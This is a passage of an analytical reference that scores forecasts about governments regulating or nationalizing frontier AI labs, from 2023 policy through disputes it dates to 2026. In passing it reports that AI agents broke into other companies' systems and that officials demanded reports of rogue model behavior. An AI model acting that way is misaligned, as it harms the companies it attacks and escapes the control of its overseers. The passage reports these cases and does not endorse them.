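On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 trusted American organizations. He lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable was back the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised at the time to give federal agencies new models to test before release, assign research teams to the government's concerns, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for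 rating weaknesses in safeguards.

The order may have been partly further punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, as some observers thought, but the experience of another developer, evidently OpenAI, suggests that this wasn't the only reason. On the day Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos, that developer said it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Anthropic had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and that refusal may explain the difference in treatment as much as the Pentagon dispute does.

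The order was the most forceful condition the US government is known to have imposed on a frontier lab's product. When officials decided which organizations could have Mythos, they permitted Anthropic to serve those customers but did not order it to. Anthropic kept selling its other models and could still choose what to build next. Anthropic also said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that Congress had set out in law.

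## Which forecasts did 2023 confirm or overturn?

The events of 2023 overturned the expectation that governments would leave AI companies alone. They confirmed most of Leung's forecast of tighter rules and export controls, and part of Hogarth's forecast of more state intervention. They barely tested the forecasts of nationalization and seizure, most of which concern a later stage of AI. The lack of a takeover counts more heavily against those forecasts if officials in 2023 thought that stage was close.

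The scorecard uses the four verdicts from the start of this reference and splits a forecast where its parts fared differently.

| Forecast | Verdict for 2023 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Governments stay passive, or AI companies are too big to regulate | Overturned | Biden ordered labs to report on their models, and Italy restricted ChatGPT |
| Companies keep the lead in building AI | Confirmed | No government is known to have trained a frontier model |
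| Kemendo: a corporation builds the military that wins | Untested | No deadline, and no such contest took place |
| Leung: tighter rules and export controls | Confirmed, mostly | The reporting duty and the October chip rule |
| Leung: companies split over defense work | Confirmed | Some labs banned military use while other AI companies sold to the Pentagon |
| Leung: researchers lose influence | Overturned for 2023 | Researchers helped to put extinction risk on the political agenda |
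| Hogarth: rapid progress forces governments to act | Confirmed | The United States and Britain both acted within a year of ChatGPT's release |
| Hogarth: much more use of the strongest tools | Overturned for frontier labs | No nationalization, and hardly any blocked deals |
| Hogarth: no US antitrust action against Google or Amazon | Overturned | The government sued both |
| Bostrom: agencies monitor AI projects, then nationalize | Untested | Few scientists or officials thought superintelligence was imminent |
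| Bostrom: politicians who fear AI might regulate or outlaw it | Too vague to score | "Might" fits any outcome |
| Christiano: states confiscate a dominant firm's assets | Untested | No AI company dominated the economy |
| Musk: governments take AI at gunpoint, if necessary | Untested | No deadline, and no government badly needed something a lab refused to give |
| Levin and Maas: a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project | Untested | No sign that officials saw a clear engineering route to AGI |
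| Online discussion: states nationalize or oversee promising projects | Too vague to score | A single questionnaire could count as overseeing |

### Governments acted, but companies kept the lead

People who expected governments to do nothing useful about AI had some decent arguments. In online discussions, skeptics pointed out that governments still funded gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even after a pandemic had killed millions. Stopping that funding looked far easier than controlling AI, so they saw little reason to expect governments to do better there.

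Leung gave a more general reason for doubt in *Why companies should be leading on AI governance* (2018). She argued that governments write rules as if technology did not change, and that they have too few experts to judge where a fast-moving technology is going. She thought they would therefore either clamp down early out of fear or do too little too late.

Governments took mild action in 2023, short of a clampdown, but they weren't passive. Under Biden's order, a company that willfully refused to answer questions risked a fine, and its executives risked prison. We can't judge whether governments did too little too late until we know how much time they had.

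An example from the same talk was a better guide to 2023. Leung described how companies that make DNA to order began screening their customers voluntarily, and how the US government adopted the practice as policy a couple of years later. AI testing followed a similar pattern in 2023, but faster. Some labs were already testing their models for dangerous abilities when the White House got companies to promise publicly in July that they would run such tests. In October, Biden ordered companies to report the results.

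Events in 2023 confirmed the passivity forecast only in a weaker form, in which "leaving AI to the companies" meant that governments would not tell labs what to build.

### Leung's mixed results

The October 2023 chip rule is probably the scorecard's clearest confirmation of a forecast. The Commerce Department notice that Leung cited in 2019 had listed AI chips among eleven kinds of AI technology that might face export controls. The 2023 rule covered only hardware, which is much harder to copy than software, so it didn't test her doubts about software controls.

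She was right that the state would tighten the rules, but she expected it to do so largely through legislation, and took the six AI bills she counted in Congress in 2017 and 2018 as a sign of this. Congress passed no law regulating frontier labs in 2023. Biden relied on a 1950 statute instead, which is why Trump could later end the reporting duty without Congress. She also expected the government to press AI companies harder to serve defense. There was little sign of that in 2023 but a great deal in 2026, when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic.

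Her forecast that AI researchers would lose influence did badly in 2023. The year's public warnings came largely from scientists, and politicians listened to them. In November, OpenAI's staff prevailed over their own board. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were backing their chief executive and protecting valuable shares, whereas she had in mind employees who object to what their company does.

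At the end of her thesis, Leung listed ways AI might break the historical pattern. One was that its "mission-oriented" researchers could become a coordinated political force, which fits 2023 better than her main forecast does. Because she named this exception in advance without saying how likely it was, her thesis as a whole is harder to refute.

She also expected the state to restrict the movement of researchers. One of the tools she listed was the "deemed export" control, which treats giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Her forecast looked wrong in 2023, when Biden's order told agencies to make it easier for foreign AI experts to get visas. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed a similar control, requiring a license before even Anthropic's own foreign employees could use the company's newest models, which made the forecast look rather good.

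### Hogarth and the bottom of his list

Hogarth predicted that progress in machine learning would force governments to act, and it did. The AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a collection of essays on national AI policies, takes its title from his phrase. Its editors concluded that the policies had largely reinforced the idea that AI is important enough to deserve government strategies and spending, and that governments were also promoting AI through their own purchases. Funding and purchasing are mild measures that most governments were already using when Hogarth wrote.

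Hogarth had expected governments to make much more use of the harsher measures on his list over "the next few years". Five years on, in 2023, neither Britain nor the United States had nationalized a lab, and neither is known to have blocked the takeover of one. The nearest case that year was a small one, in which the US government reportedly made a Saudi-backed fund sell its stake in Rain AI, a chip start-up. In August Biden ordered restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI, roughly the reverse of Hogarth's item about governments keeping foreign money out of their own companies.

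His forecast did reasonably well for chips but poorly for labs. The best evidence for it comes from the chip industry shortly before 2023. In 2021 the British government ordered a national security review of Nvidia's plan to buy Arm, a British chip designer, and American regulators sued to stop the deal. Nvidia dropped it in February 2022.

Hogarth was wrong about antitrust. He wrote that Washington would hold back "for now" because competition with China would protect companies like Google and Amazon. This was arguably right for two years, until the Justice Department sued Google in 2020. The department sued Google again in January 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon that September. The government was also restricting chip sales to China by then, so competition with China had not protected the companies from antitrust suits.

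### Did any lab refuse a government in 2023?

Musk's forecast applies only when a government wants a lab's technology and the lab refuses to hand it over. That happened once in 2023, on a small scale, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind refused to give British officials their model weights. The officials dropped the request.

The British government backed down without trying to compel the labs, which counts slightly against Musk's forecast. But he had written "if necessary", and the weights turned out not to be necessary. Britain also had no law that clearly allowed it to take them, and two of the three labs were American. A fair test would need a government that believed it could not do without the technology. The Pentagon came closer to that in February 2026, but it could still turn to other suppliers.

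### Did scientists think superintelligence was near?

Bostrom's forecast of nationalization depends on many prestigious scientists coming to believe that there is a substantial chance superintelligence is "just around the corner". This belief was more widespread in 2023 than ever before, though it had previously been rare.

The two best-known public warnings of 2023 don't settle which forecasts were right. In March, the signatories of a letter calling for a pause wrote that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, and asked whether people should build minds that might "eventually" outsmart and replace them. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined many leading scientists in signing a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics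 and nuclear war.

Neither text gives a date for superintelligence, so a scientist who expected it in 2070 could have signed both. The texts are therefore weak evidence that the signatories thought the danger was close. They are good evidence that prominent people thought it was serious, which matters for Bostrom's separate forecast about regulation.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, both said in 2023 that human-level AI could be roughly five to 20 years away. Hinton had previously thought it would take 30 to 50 years or longer, and he stressed that he had little confidence in the new figure. OpenAI wrote in July that superintelligence seemed far off but could arrive within the decade. LeCun thought that human-level AI was not close and that fears of a machine takeover were absurd.

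In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 published AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers' combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, the 50% date had been 2060.

Whether this meets Bostrom's condition depends on what "substantial" means. A 10% chance within four years could count, since nobody would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing. But "just around the corner" usually means that something is expected soon, and the median forecast was 2047. The respondents were also forecasting human-level performance, which might come some time before superintelligence. On balance, the condition held only for a few famous scientists, not the profession as a whole.

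In 2017, Yudkowsky predicted that there would be no fire alarm and that experts would keep disagreeing. Only the second prediction held. ChatGPT alarmed many politicians, and some people who had expected governments not to react later admitted that they had been too pessimistic.

### What did officials believe?

The views of government officials matter more than those of scientists because only governments can nationalize AI labs. Most of the public evidence suggests that officials took AI risk seriously but did not expect superintelligence soon.

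Sunak gave the clearest statement in a speech on October 26, 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit. He said that in the most extreme and unlikely cases humanity could lose control of a superintelligent AI, but that people did not need to lose sleep over this "right now" and that some experts thought it would never happen. In a paper on scenarios for 2030, published around the same time, the Government Office for Science could not rule out that advanced AI would threaten human existence, but noted that many experts thought this very unlikely. Sunak's reassurance suggests that he did not plan to take over DeepMind, although leaders sometimes reassure the public about things that worry them.

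Biden's order does not use the terms "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence", although one of its examples of a dangerous ability is escaping human control. In a speech in London on the summit's opening day, Vice President Harris widened the meaning of "existential" threats, asking whether it was not existential for an old man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm. At a White House briefing in March, people laughed when a reporter asked about Yudkowsky's warning that everyone on Earth would die. The laughter shows how strange the idea still sounded in Washington, but it is poor evidence of what the president's advisers thought in private.

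Some people close to power took short timelines more seriously. In June 2023, Matt Clifford, a technology investor who helped organize the Bletchley summit for Sunak, discussed the possibility that machines would surpass human intelligence within two years, which he placed at the "bullish end" of the range. Ben Buchanan, who had been Biden's adviser on AI, told the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that systems deserving the name AGI would quite likely arrive during Trump's second term. If he already believed this in office, then at least one person in Biden's White House held the relevant belief. But he said it more than a year after the events of 2023, and it doesn't show that Biden agreed with him.

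Bostrom's forecast of nationalization remains untested. His forecast about regulation depended only on political elites taking the risk seriously, and by November 2023 many did. At Bletchley that month, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Some regulation followed, but no ban. This outcome fits his forecast, but the forecast would also have held if governments had done nothing, because he wrote only that they "might" regulate or outlaw such work.

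### Was Bostrom naive about the security state?

The sociologist Carrigan, who found Bostrom "an astute analyst in many ways", briefly called him naive about technology firms' existing ties to the security state. That criticism can be extended into an argument that a government which already has contracts, cleared staff and regular contact with a company knows about it and has little reason to buy it.

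The defense industry is evidence that a government can control companies without owning them, and Bostrom (2025) makes a similar observation in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. The US government usually owns no part of companies like Lockheed Martin, yet it controls them more tightly than it does most private firms. It is their main customer, grants their security clearances, restricts what they may tell foreigners, and places its own inspectors in their factories. If frontier labs came under similar controls, the state could end up directing them without nationalizing them.

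Bostrom's forecast was conditional. He described what agencies would do once scientists commonly thought superintelligence was imminent, so the absence of nationalization before then doesn't show that he was naive, and the events of 2023 don't prove him wrong. Carrigan's criticism didn't rely on those events, though. It was about how power works, and it would apply even if scientists did hold that view.

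But his premise does not fit the frontier labs of 2023 well. Google, Microsoft and Amazon had long sold to the government, but OpenAI still banned military use of its models, Anthropic had barely begun to work with federal agencies, and the Pentagon was only starting to explore uses for generative AI. Close ties can also give a government a reason to attempt a takeover, although they can make one unnecessary. In 2026, when Anthropic was embedded in classified work, the connection made a confrontation more likely because the Pentagon had come to depend on a product whose maker set limits on it.

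Supporters of the forecast could use the conditional reply to defend it forever, unless they said in advance what would show that the condition held. A leaked or published intelligence assessment that superintelligence had a substantial chance of arriving within about three years would be good evidence, especially if ministers or the president then changed budgets or defense plans because of it. If the leading labs were still free to decide what to build and for whom a year or two after that, it would count strongly against Bostrom's forecast.

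### How far should 2023 move anyone's opinion?

A calculation with invented but reasonable numbers shows how much depends on what officials believed. Take two hypotheses:

- *Takeover*: states take over the leading labs when they think superintelligence is near.
- *Regulation*: states only ever regulate the labs.

Suppose a neutral reader starts by giving each hypothesis a 50% chance. The record of 2023 is that governments imposed modest rules and took over nothing. If officials did not think superintelligence was near, both hypotheses predict roughly this record. Say that it had a probability of 0.8 under *takeover* and 0.9 under *regulation*. Neither figure is 1, because governments might also have done nothing, or panicked. By Bayes' rule, the probability of *takeover* after seeing the record is

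(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.40 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 47%.

A whole year without a takeover has moved the reader by three percentage points.

Now suppose that officials did think superintelligence was near. Under *takeover*, a year of modest rules would then be surprising, so its probability drops from 0.8 to, say, 0.2. Under *regulation* it stays at 0.9. The result is

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.10 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 18%.

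The same events count for far more, though nothing has changed except what was in officials' heads.

In practice the reader can't be sure what officials believed. If the chance that they thought superintelligence was near is *q*, and is the same under both hypotheses, then the probability of the record under *takeover* is a weighted average:

0.2*q* + 0.8(1 − *q*) = 0.8 − 0.6*q*.

| Chance that officials thought superintelligence was near | Probability of *takeover* after 2023 |
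|---|---|
| 0% | 47% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 50% | 36% |
| 100% | 18% |

The public statements of 2023 suggest perhaps a 10% chance that officials expected superintelligence soon, which leaves the probability of *takeover* at 45%. To lower that probability to 25%, a reader would have to be about 83% sure that officials expected superintelligence soon and still chose to respond with questionnaires.

The same method shows why the events of 2023 were strong evidence against forecasts of passivity but barely helped to distinguish *regulation* from *takeover*. We can add a third hypothesis, that governments leave AI companies alone, and give all three equal probabilities at the start. If passive governments had only a 5% chance of producing the record of 2023, and officials did not think superintelligence was near, the probability of passivity falls from 33% to about 3%, while *regulation* rises to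 51% and *takeover* to 46%.

### What the forecasters have said since

Bostrom now argues against nationalization. In his 2025 paper, he recommends that private companies build AGI under government rules, with shareholders from around the world. He points out that US government ownership would exclude about 96% of the world's population.

Bostrom does not say in the paper that his earlier forecast was wrong, and parts of the paper suggest that he still takes the possibility of nationalization seriously. He thinks AGI companies may become more vulnerable to it than defense contractors are, especially if they make enormous profits or become central to national security. Defense contractors protect themselves partly by spreading factories across important political districts, whereas AI companies employ few people for their size, and voters may blame them for destroying jobs. He therefore wants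 governments to pledge in laws and treaties not to expropriate the companies, and some of the companies' data centers to be abroad, where the US government would find it harder to seize them. His concern about windfall profits is also closer to Christiano's earlier condition, that a firm has grown too rich, than to the condition in Bostrom's own book, a scientific consensus.

Leung's emphasis shifted sooner. In 2018 she wanted companies to lead, but by the time she worked for a government, she saw governments as almost the only legitimate decision-makers. Hogarth moved in the same direction with his 2023 essay on "God-like AI".

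Carrigan has since put a notice on his post, saying that it is very old and that his thinking may have moved on.

Other writers have kept the idea of state control but dropped nationalization. *Whether governments will control AGI is important*, a later essay on LessWrong, dismisses nationalizing the labs as too clumsy to be realistic, particularly if AGI comes soon. It argues that military and intelligence officials have many informal ways to stay informed and involved until it is time to take control openly. This forecast may well be more realistic than Bostrom's, but it is harder to refute, because an observer who sees no takeover can't tell whether the state is waiting or uninterested.

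### Weaknesses of the test

ChatGPT had been public for only 13 months at the end of 2023, which is a short time for judging forecasts of state control. Physicists first warned President Roosevelt about an atomic bomb in 1939. At the end of 1940, the US government's nuclear effort still consisted of a small committee and a little research money, and the Manhattan Project did not begin in earnest until 1942.

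The public record may also be incomplete. Bostrom notes that Harry Truman did not know about the Manhattan Project as vice president, and that only a handful of leaders in Congress did. A takeover of a lab with hundreds of employees and several large investors would be much harder to hide than monitoring. The first half of Bostrom's forecast, that agencies would start to watch the leading projects, might therefore have come true in 2023 without anyone outside government noticing.

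Two countries are a small sample, and for takeovers the sample is really one country, because all three leading labs were American or American-owned. Britain could have seized DeepMind's London office, but Google would still have had its computers abroad and probably copies of the models. British restraint is therefore weak evidence of what a government does when it could take control of a leading lab.

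China would have made a better second case. Hogarth noted in 2018 that Chinese technology companies were much more closely tied to national policy than Western ones, and that there was talk of the state taking 1% "special management shares" in them. In January 2023 a state-backed fund took such a stake in a subsidiary of Alibaba, which was developing large AI models. Including China would improve the score of his forecast about the bottom of the list, though a 1% stake in a subsidiary is far from nationalization.

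Hindsight also affects the choice of forecasts. People remember Bostrom's paragraph and Musk's tweet because governments later became involved with AI, and they have forgotten many other predictions. This most affects the case for expecting governments to stay passive, because so few forecasts of that kind were published. The scorecard compares a handful of careful works about state action with one founder's tweet and some headlines about big companies, so it was always likely to favor the people who expected governments to act.

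Some of the forecasters helped to bring about the events that tested their forecasts. Hogarth chaired the British taskforce, Leung worked for it and Christiano advised it. In 2018 Clifford called Hogarth's essay "a must read" in his newsletter, *Matt's Thoughts In Between*, and was especially interested in its idea that countries without their own AI capabilities could become client states of those that have them. In 2023 he helped the British prime minister bring governments together at Bletchley. Hogarth had also thanked Clifford for his comments on the essay, along with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic.

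The success of Hogarth's general forecast is less impressive because governments acted partly on the advice of people who had expected them to act. Forecasts of a takeover could instead help prevent one. A lab whose leaders have read Bostrom can spread its data centers and shareholders across many countries, as he now recommends, and if no government ever seizes the lab, his forecast may be part of the reason.

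## Was 2023 ordinary regulation or the first step toward takeover?

By the end of 2023, the US government could make labs answer questions about their largest planned models, and Britain had asked to test new models before release. A government that only wanted information might have started this way, but so might one preparing to take over the labs, so we can't tell from these measures alone which it was. What governments did over the next three years can help, because the two interpretations imply different next steps.

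Calling the government's 2023 actions a first step toward takeover implies that they helped cause what came later. If Washington cracked down in 2026 for new reasons, using powers it already had before 2023, then the 2023 actions did not lead to the crackdown.

### Questions and nothing more

On the simplest interpretation, the government's actions in 2023 were mild regulation. Labs reported to the government, or promised to, and then released the models they chose to. The best evidence for this is that Biden used the Defense Production Act to require reports, when it would also have let him issue priority orders to labs. He set the reporting threshold above every model then on sale. These choices make more sense as preparation for models that might turn out to be dangerous than as the start of a takeover.

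The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* separates normal policymaking from "extraordinary" measures, such as restricting what companies can release. It argues for making society more resilient to AI's risks instead of taking such measures. Neither the US nor the UK government restricted a release in 2023, so by this standard both stayed within normal policymaking.

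But light regulation may not have been able to last. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) wrote that they had seen no credible account of how it could remain stable in the long run. They expected governments to become more involved as AI grew more important to armies and economies. That doesn't make a takeover the likely outcome, though, because besides a US national project they describe an international halt to frontier AI, which they favor, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's work.

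Another objection is to how the US government used its power. Normally Congress passes a law, and an agency then publishes a draft rule, takes comments and defends the result in court. The reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 at least went out for comment, but much of what followed in 2026 did not. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) describes Trump's approach to regulation as broad executive discretion. Londono (2026) warned in the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish labs has few clear limits. The liberal Center for American Progress complained that Trump had taken control of frontier releases in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress.

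If 2023 was the start of ordinary regulation, the Commerce Department should have finished its rule, Congress might have passed a statute, and labs should have kept deciding what to release. Labs mostly did keep deciding, but Commerce did not finish the rule and Congress did not pass a statute. "Ordinary regulation" therefore describes 2023 well, though it did not predict the next three years in Washington well.

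### Thirteen sets of levers

Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, argued that the US government would gain control of frontier labs one measure at a time as its worries about national security grew. They published the essay in August 2024 for the research group Convergence Analysis, and said they were describing these measures without recommending them. They listed 13 sets of policy levers, each running roughly from mild to severe:

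| Area | A mild lever | A severe lever | Closest federal measure by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Live data on a lab's operations | Officials stationed permanently in the lab | Voluntary tests of new models |
| Management | Government advisers to the lab's leaders | Government appoints executives | None known |
| Joint projects | One-off contracts | Key labs merge into a federal agency | Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each |
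| Development | Reports on large training runs | A ban on training above a threshold | The 2024 survey |
| Customers | A list of major customers | A state agency as sole distributor | The June 2026 license requirement for foreign users |
| Uses | Reports on how customers use models | A state agency decides all uses | None known |
| Computing power | Reports on chips and clusters | State ownership of clusters | The 2024 survey and chip export controls |
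| Staff | Security clearances | Conscription of researchers | Clearances for classified work |
| Research | Secrecy rules for some findings | State ownership of inventions | None known |
| Cybersecurity | Reports of security incidents | Compulsory attacks by government testers | The October 2026 demand for reports of rogue behavior |
| Containment | Isolated test environments | A federal off switch | None known |
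| Shares | A minority stake, such as 10–25% | A full buyout | Talks about a 5% stake |
| Taxes and profits | Limits on moving profits abroad | Caps on investors' returns | Bills and proposals only |

Most of what the US government had done by December 2026 was relatively mild. It came closest to a severe measure in June 2026, when for only a few days the commerce secretary chose which organizations could have Anthropic's Mythos 5.

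The list also lacks a lever for the biggest dispute of 2026. Under "uses", Cheng and Katzke imagined the government forbidding dangerous applications, such as autonomous weapons and some kinds of surveillance. In the 2026 dispute, the Pentagon wanted the lab to remove limits that the lab itself had set.

Cheng and Katzke had several reasons for thinking full nationalization unlikely. American officials tend to credit private competition for the country's lead in AI, and since the 1980s they have handed more work to companies. Nationalization would remove competitors and reduce the variety of approaches. It would also be very difficult. In 2024 Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and Nvidia about $3 trillion. The government could try to buy only the AI labs, but these are closely integrated with the rest of the companies. Finally, officials could probably get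 what they wanted by combining milder measures. Even in the harshest of their scenarios, set in 2035, the government nationalizes a single biotech start-up whose AI makes it easy to design lethal viruses, and leaves the big AI labs in private hands.

One reader objected that these reasons treat AI as a normal technology, and that a government terrified of superintelligence would find a way around share prices and lawsuits. That seems right, so the argument applies only to governments that are worried but not terrified. A co-author of the essay replied that officials might take three to five years to become as concerned as AI researchers, and that they would try many of the available policy tools in the meantime. Whether the government then took over the labs would probably depend on whether those tools had worked.

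That reply implies that governments escalate when a mild measure fails. This fits what happened in 2026 when Anthropic reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 and the Commerce Department then imposed a license requirement. But when the Pentagon could not get the contract terms it wanted that year, it threatened a compulsory order and then bought from Anthropic's competitors. Whether a government escalates may therefore depend on whether the lab has competitors that will do what it refuses to do.

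Another reader pointed out that contracts and some forms of oversight hardly deserve the term "soft nationalization", and the response was a concession that the label "definitely breaks down on a case-by-case basis". If the term covers both a questionnaire and a buyout, it also covers the government actions of 2023, but applying it to them doesn't help predict what comes next.

### Aschenbrenner's Project

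Leopold Aschenbrenner expected a much more sudden change. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he forecast that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He called it an "insane proposition" that the government would let a start-up develop superintelligence.

In his account, 2023 was when Washington began to wake up. AGI went from a fringe topic to the subject of Senate hearings and international summits within a year, and he thought a couple more years like that would make drastic action thinkable. The sequence he expected was roughly this:

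1. AI keeps improving in leaps, and scientists, executives and officials gradually agree that superintelligence is close.
2. A frightening demonstration follows, such as AI that helps novices make biological weapons or hacks critical systems by itself.
3. Around 2026 or 2027, officials start asking whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI.
4. The leading labs merge, Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

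He gave several reasons why the state would have to be in charge. He doubted that any private company could keep its model weights from Chinese spies without the intelligence agencies' help. He also did not think a chief executive should command what would be the most powerful weapon in the world. In his view, the labs' own safeguards had "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably a reference to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to fire Sam Altman, and regulation would be too slow once the situation was changing every week.

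A slow start does not count against this forecast. The atomic bomb effort also began slowly. Aschenbrenner pointed out that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for his first research funding and got only $6,000. In early 2020, American officials were still playing down Covid weeks before Congress spent more than a tenth of national income on it. Biden's questionnaire could likewise have been a small first step toward takeover. But most small government programs stay small, and people remember Fermi's because it was followed by the bomb.

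Aschenbrenner expected a joint venture, or contracts like those between the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin, not necessarily literal nationalization. He thought the labs might agree to merge "voluntarily", much as they had made promises to the White House in 2023. The comparison is weak because those promises required little of the labs. A merger would end OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as competitors, so a government would need far more pressure or money to get one.

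Something like the second step has arguably happened. In 2026 AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems, and the US government responded with the voluntary White House Accord. That is a much smaller reaction than Aschenbrenner's account suggests, though he also expected the government to be late and clumsy. He forecast that the project would be underway between late 2026 and 2028, so there are two years left for it to come true.

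### Three stages and four triggers

The Cairo Review forecast a "staged escalation" short of a takeover. In the first stage, *visibility*, the government would receive reports and test results. In the second, *conditional permission*, it would have a say over releases, customers and the sharing of model weights. The third, *operational integration*, would include secret development work, government-directed use of computing capacity and dependence on defense contracts. Outright nationalization would become a serious option only if these stages failed or a crisis struck.

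Four kinds of event could push Washington toward the third stage or beyond:

- a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, for example in hacking or biology;
- a loss of visibility, when officials learn of a major training run too late or can't assess it themselves;
- military dependence on frontier models;
- a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

In this model, Biden's 2023 order belongs to the first stage. According to the essay, the order did not seize anything, but it "normalized a crucial principle" that the state may demand exceptional knowledge of frontier models and large clusters. Trump's revocation of the order suggests that not everyone had accepted this principle.

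The stages also came out of order. The military was using Claude on classified networks by 2025, a form of integration, but the government did not restrict a frontier release until June 2026. In between, it had no compulsory reporting from the labs. An early part of the third stage, integration, therefore came before the second, restriction, and outlasted part of the first, reporting. Contracts, release restrictions and reporting duties look more like separate tools that different agencies adopt and drop than successive stages.

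The essay's triggers have held up better. It described Mythos as an early version of the first trigger, and the Fable 5 restriction followed. It also predicted that a state that depended on a model would demand "assured access and override rights". That describes the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic quite well, but the quarrel had begun before the essay appeared in June 2026, so the essay deserves little credit for predicting it. It did make a real prediction that the Fable dispute would strengthen the case for a formal review process. By December 2026 the labs had agreed to outside auditors, but Congress had not created a mandatory federal review.

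In the model, government visibility into AI labs is the first stage on the way to nationalization, but losing that visibility is one of the triggers. These roles are incompatible, because the second implies that a well-informed government is less likely to seize a lab. The essay's account of China supports the same conclusion, since Beijing can already steer AI companies through licensing, procurement and party channels and so has less need to expropriate them. If that is right, the 2023 reporting duty may have made a takeover less likely.

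### Ownership as the dividing line

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, distinguished government ownership of AI from regulation. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he called outright government ownership "hard" nationalization and equity stakes or wealth-sharing partnerships "soft" nationalization, and he opposed both. He argued that competition shows by trial and error which ideas work, whereas officials who co-owned AI would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He preferred to address AI's risks through taxes or regulations that apply to everyone.

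By this definition, nothing the United States or Britain did in 2023 was nationalization, even of the soft kind. Thierer still objected to it. In March 2024 he testified at a congressional hearing called "White House Overreach on AI" and asked for a framework like the one Congress had created for the internet in the 1990s. He objected to government review of new models for a different reason. Encode reports that he suggested such review could amount to *prior restraint*, which means requiring the state's permission before someone speaks. The First Amendment forbids this, but the argument works only if courts treat a model, at least in part, as speech.

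Others use the word "nationalization" far more loosely. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* includes the EU's AI Act, state laws and proposed licensing schemes among the interventions it opposes. If all of these are part of nationalization, then so were the government actions of 2023, and no later event could show otherwise.

Thierer's definition is easier to apply, but it leaves out much of what governments do to labs. Under it, a donated 5% stake in OpenAI with no votes would be soft nationalization, but the 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off two models would not, although the order affected Anthropic far more than such a stake would affect OpenAI. Thierer clearly cares about control too, since he and Nicholas Thielman wrote in *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* (2026) that Senator Sanders's bill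 would not nationalize AI outright but would give the government "considerable control".

### Private ownership with guarantees

Bostrom's 2025 proposal, *open global investment*, would keep AGI companies private but regulated. In one version, people anywhere could buy ordinary shares in a leading AGI company. Shares with 10 or 1,000 times as many votes might go to founders, or to citizens of countries that accept common rules for responsible AI. No single foreign country would own more than perhaps 20%.

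The host government, most likely the United States, could still block dangerous products, vet staff, and halt the development of more advanced models until they met safety standards. It would promise not to nationalize the company, impose punitive taxes on it, or force foreign shareholders to sell. In the terms used here, the state would keep visibility and conditions but give up ownership. The 2023 reporting duty would fit into such a system, which would be an alternative to a takeover.

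It is unclear whether the government's actions in 2023 were a step toward takeover. Bostrom lists the power to issue priority orders among the tools that might make investors fear "de facto expropriation". But he also thinks AI may advance too quickly for ordinary rules, in which case the government might need its own representatives inside an AI company or a formal partnership with it. He acknowledges that either arrangement could become soft nationalization.

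He supports his point that nationalization would exclude most of the world with the *Gini coefficient*, which measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to nearly 1, where one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2% of humanity, owned a national AGI project in equal shares and everyone else owned nothing, the coefficient would be

1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96.

Bostrom's rough estimate for worldwide share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92. Both figures indicate extreme inequality, so the advantage is modest, and it depends on shareholders keeping what they own.

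To protect them, he suggests technical locks and data centers abroad. For example, nine countries could each hold a digital key, and the company's American data centers would run only while at least four of the countries kept sending approval. If Washington seized the company, the countries could shut the data centers down, but only if at least six of them withheld approval.

Washington would have to agree to this. In June 2026 it was unwilling to let foreigners use two American models, so it seems very unlikely to let foreign governments switch off data centers on American soil. An official who already wanted to seize a lab might also hurry to do so before anyone installed the shutdown controls.

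Bostrom's worry about expropriation is no longer only about the distant future. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, urged the American left to seek the expropriation of AI companies. Bostrom expected enormous profits to make the companies a political target, but Ackerman objected that a "deeply dangerous enterprise" was becoming part of the security state. Close ties to government, which might protect a lab from officials, could therefore make it more of a target for voters.

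### Did control only ever increase?

The idea that 2023 began a gradual takeover needs something like a *ratchet*, a mechanism that lets control rise but not fall. If governments drop measures as easily as they adopt them, the measures don't add up to anything. The federal government's dealings with the labs went as follows:

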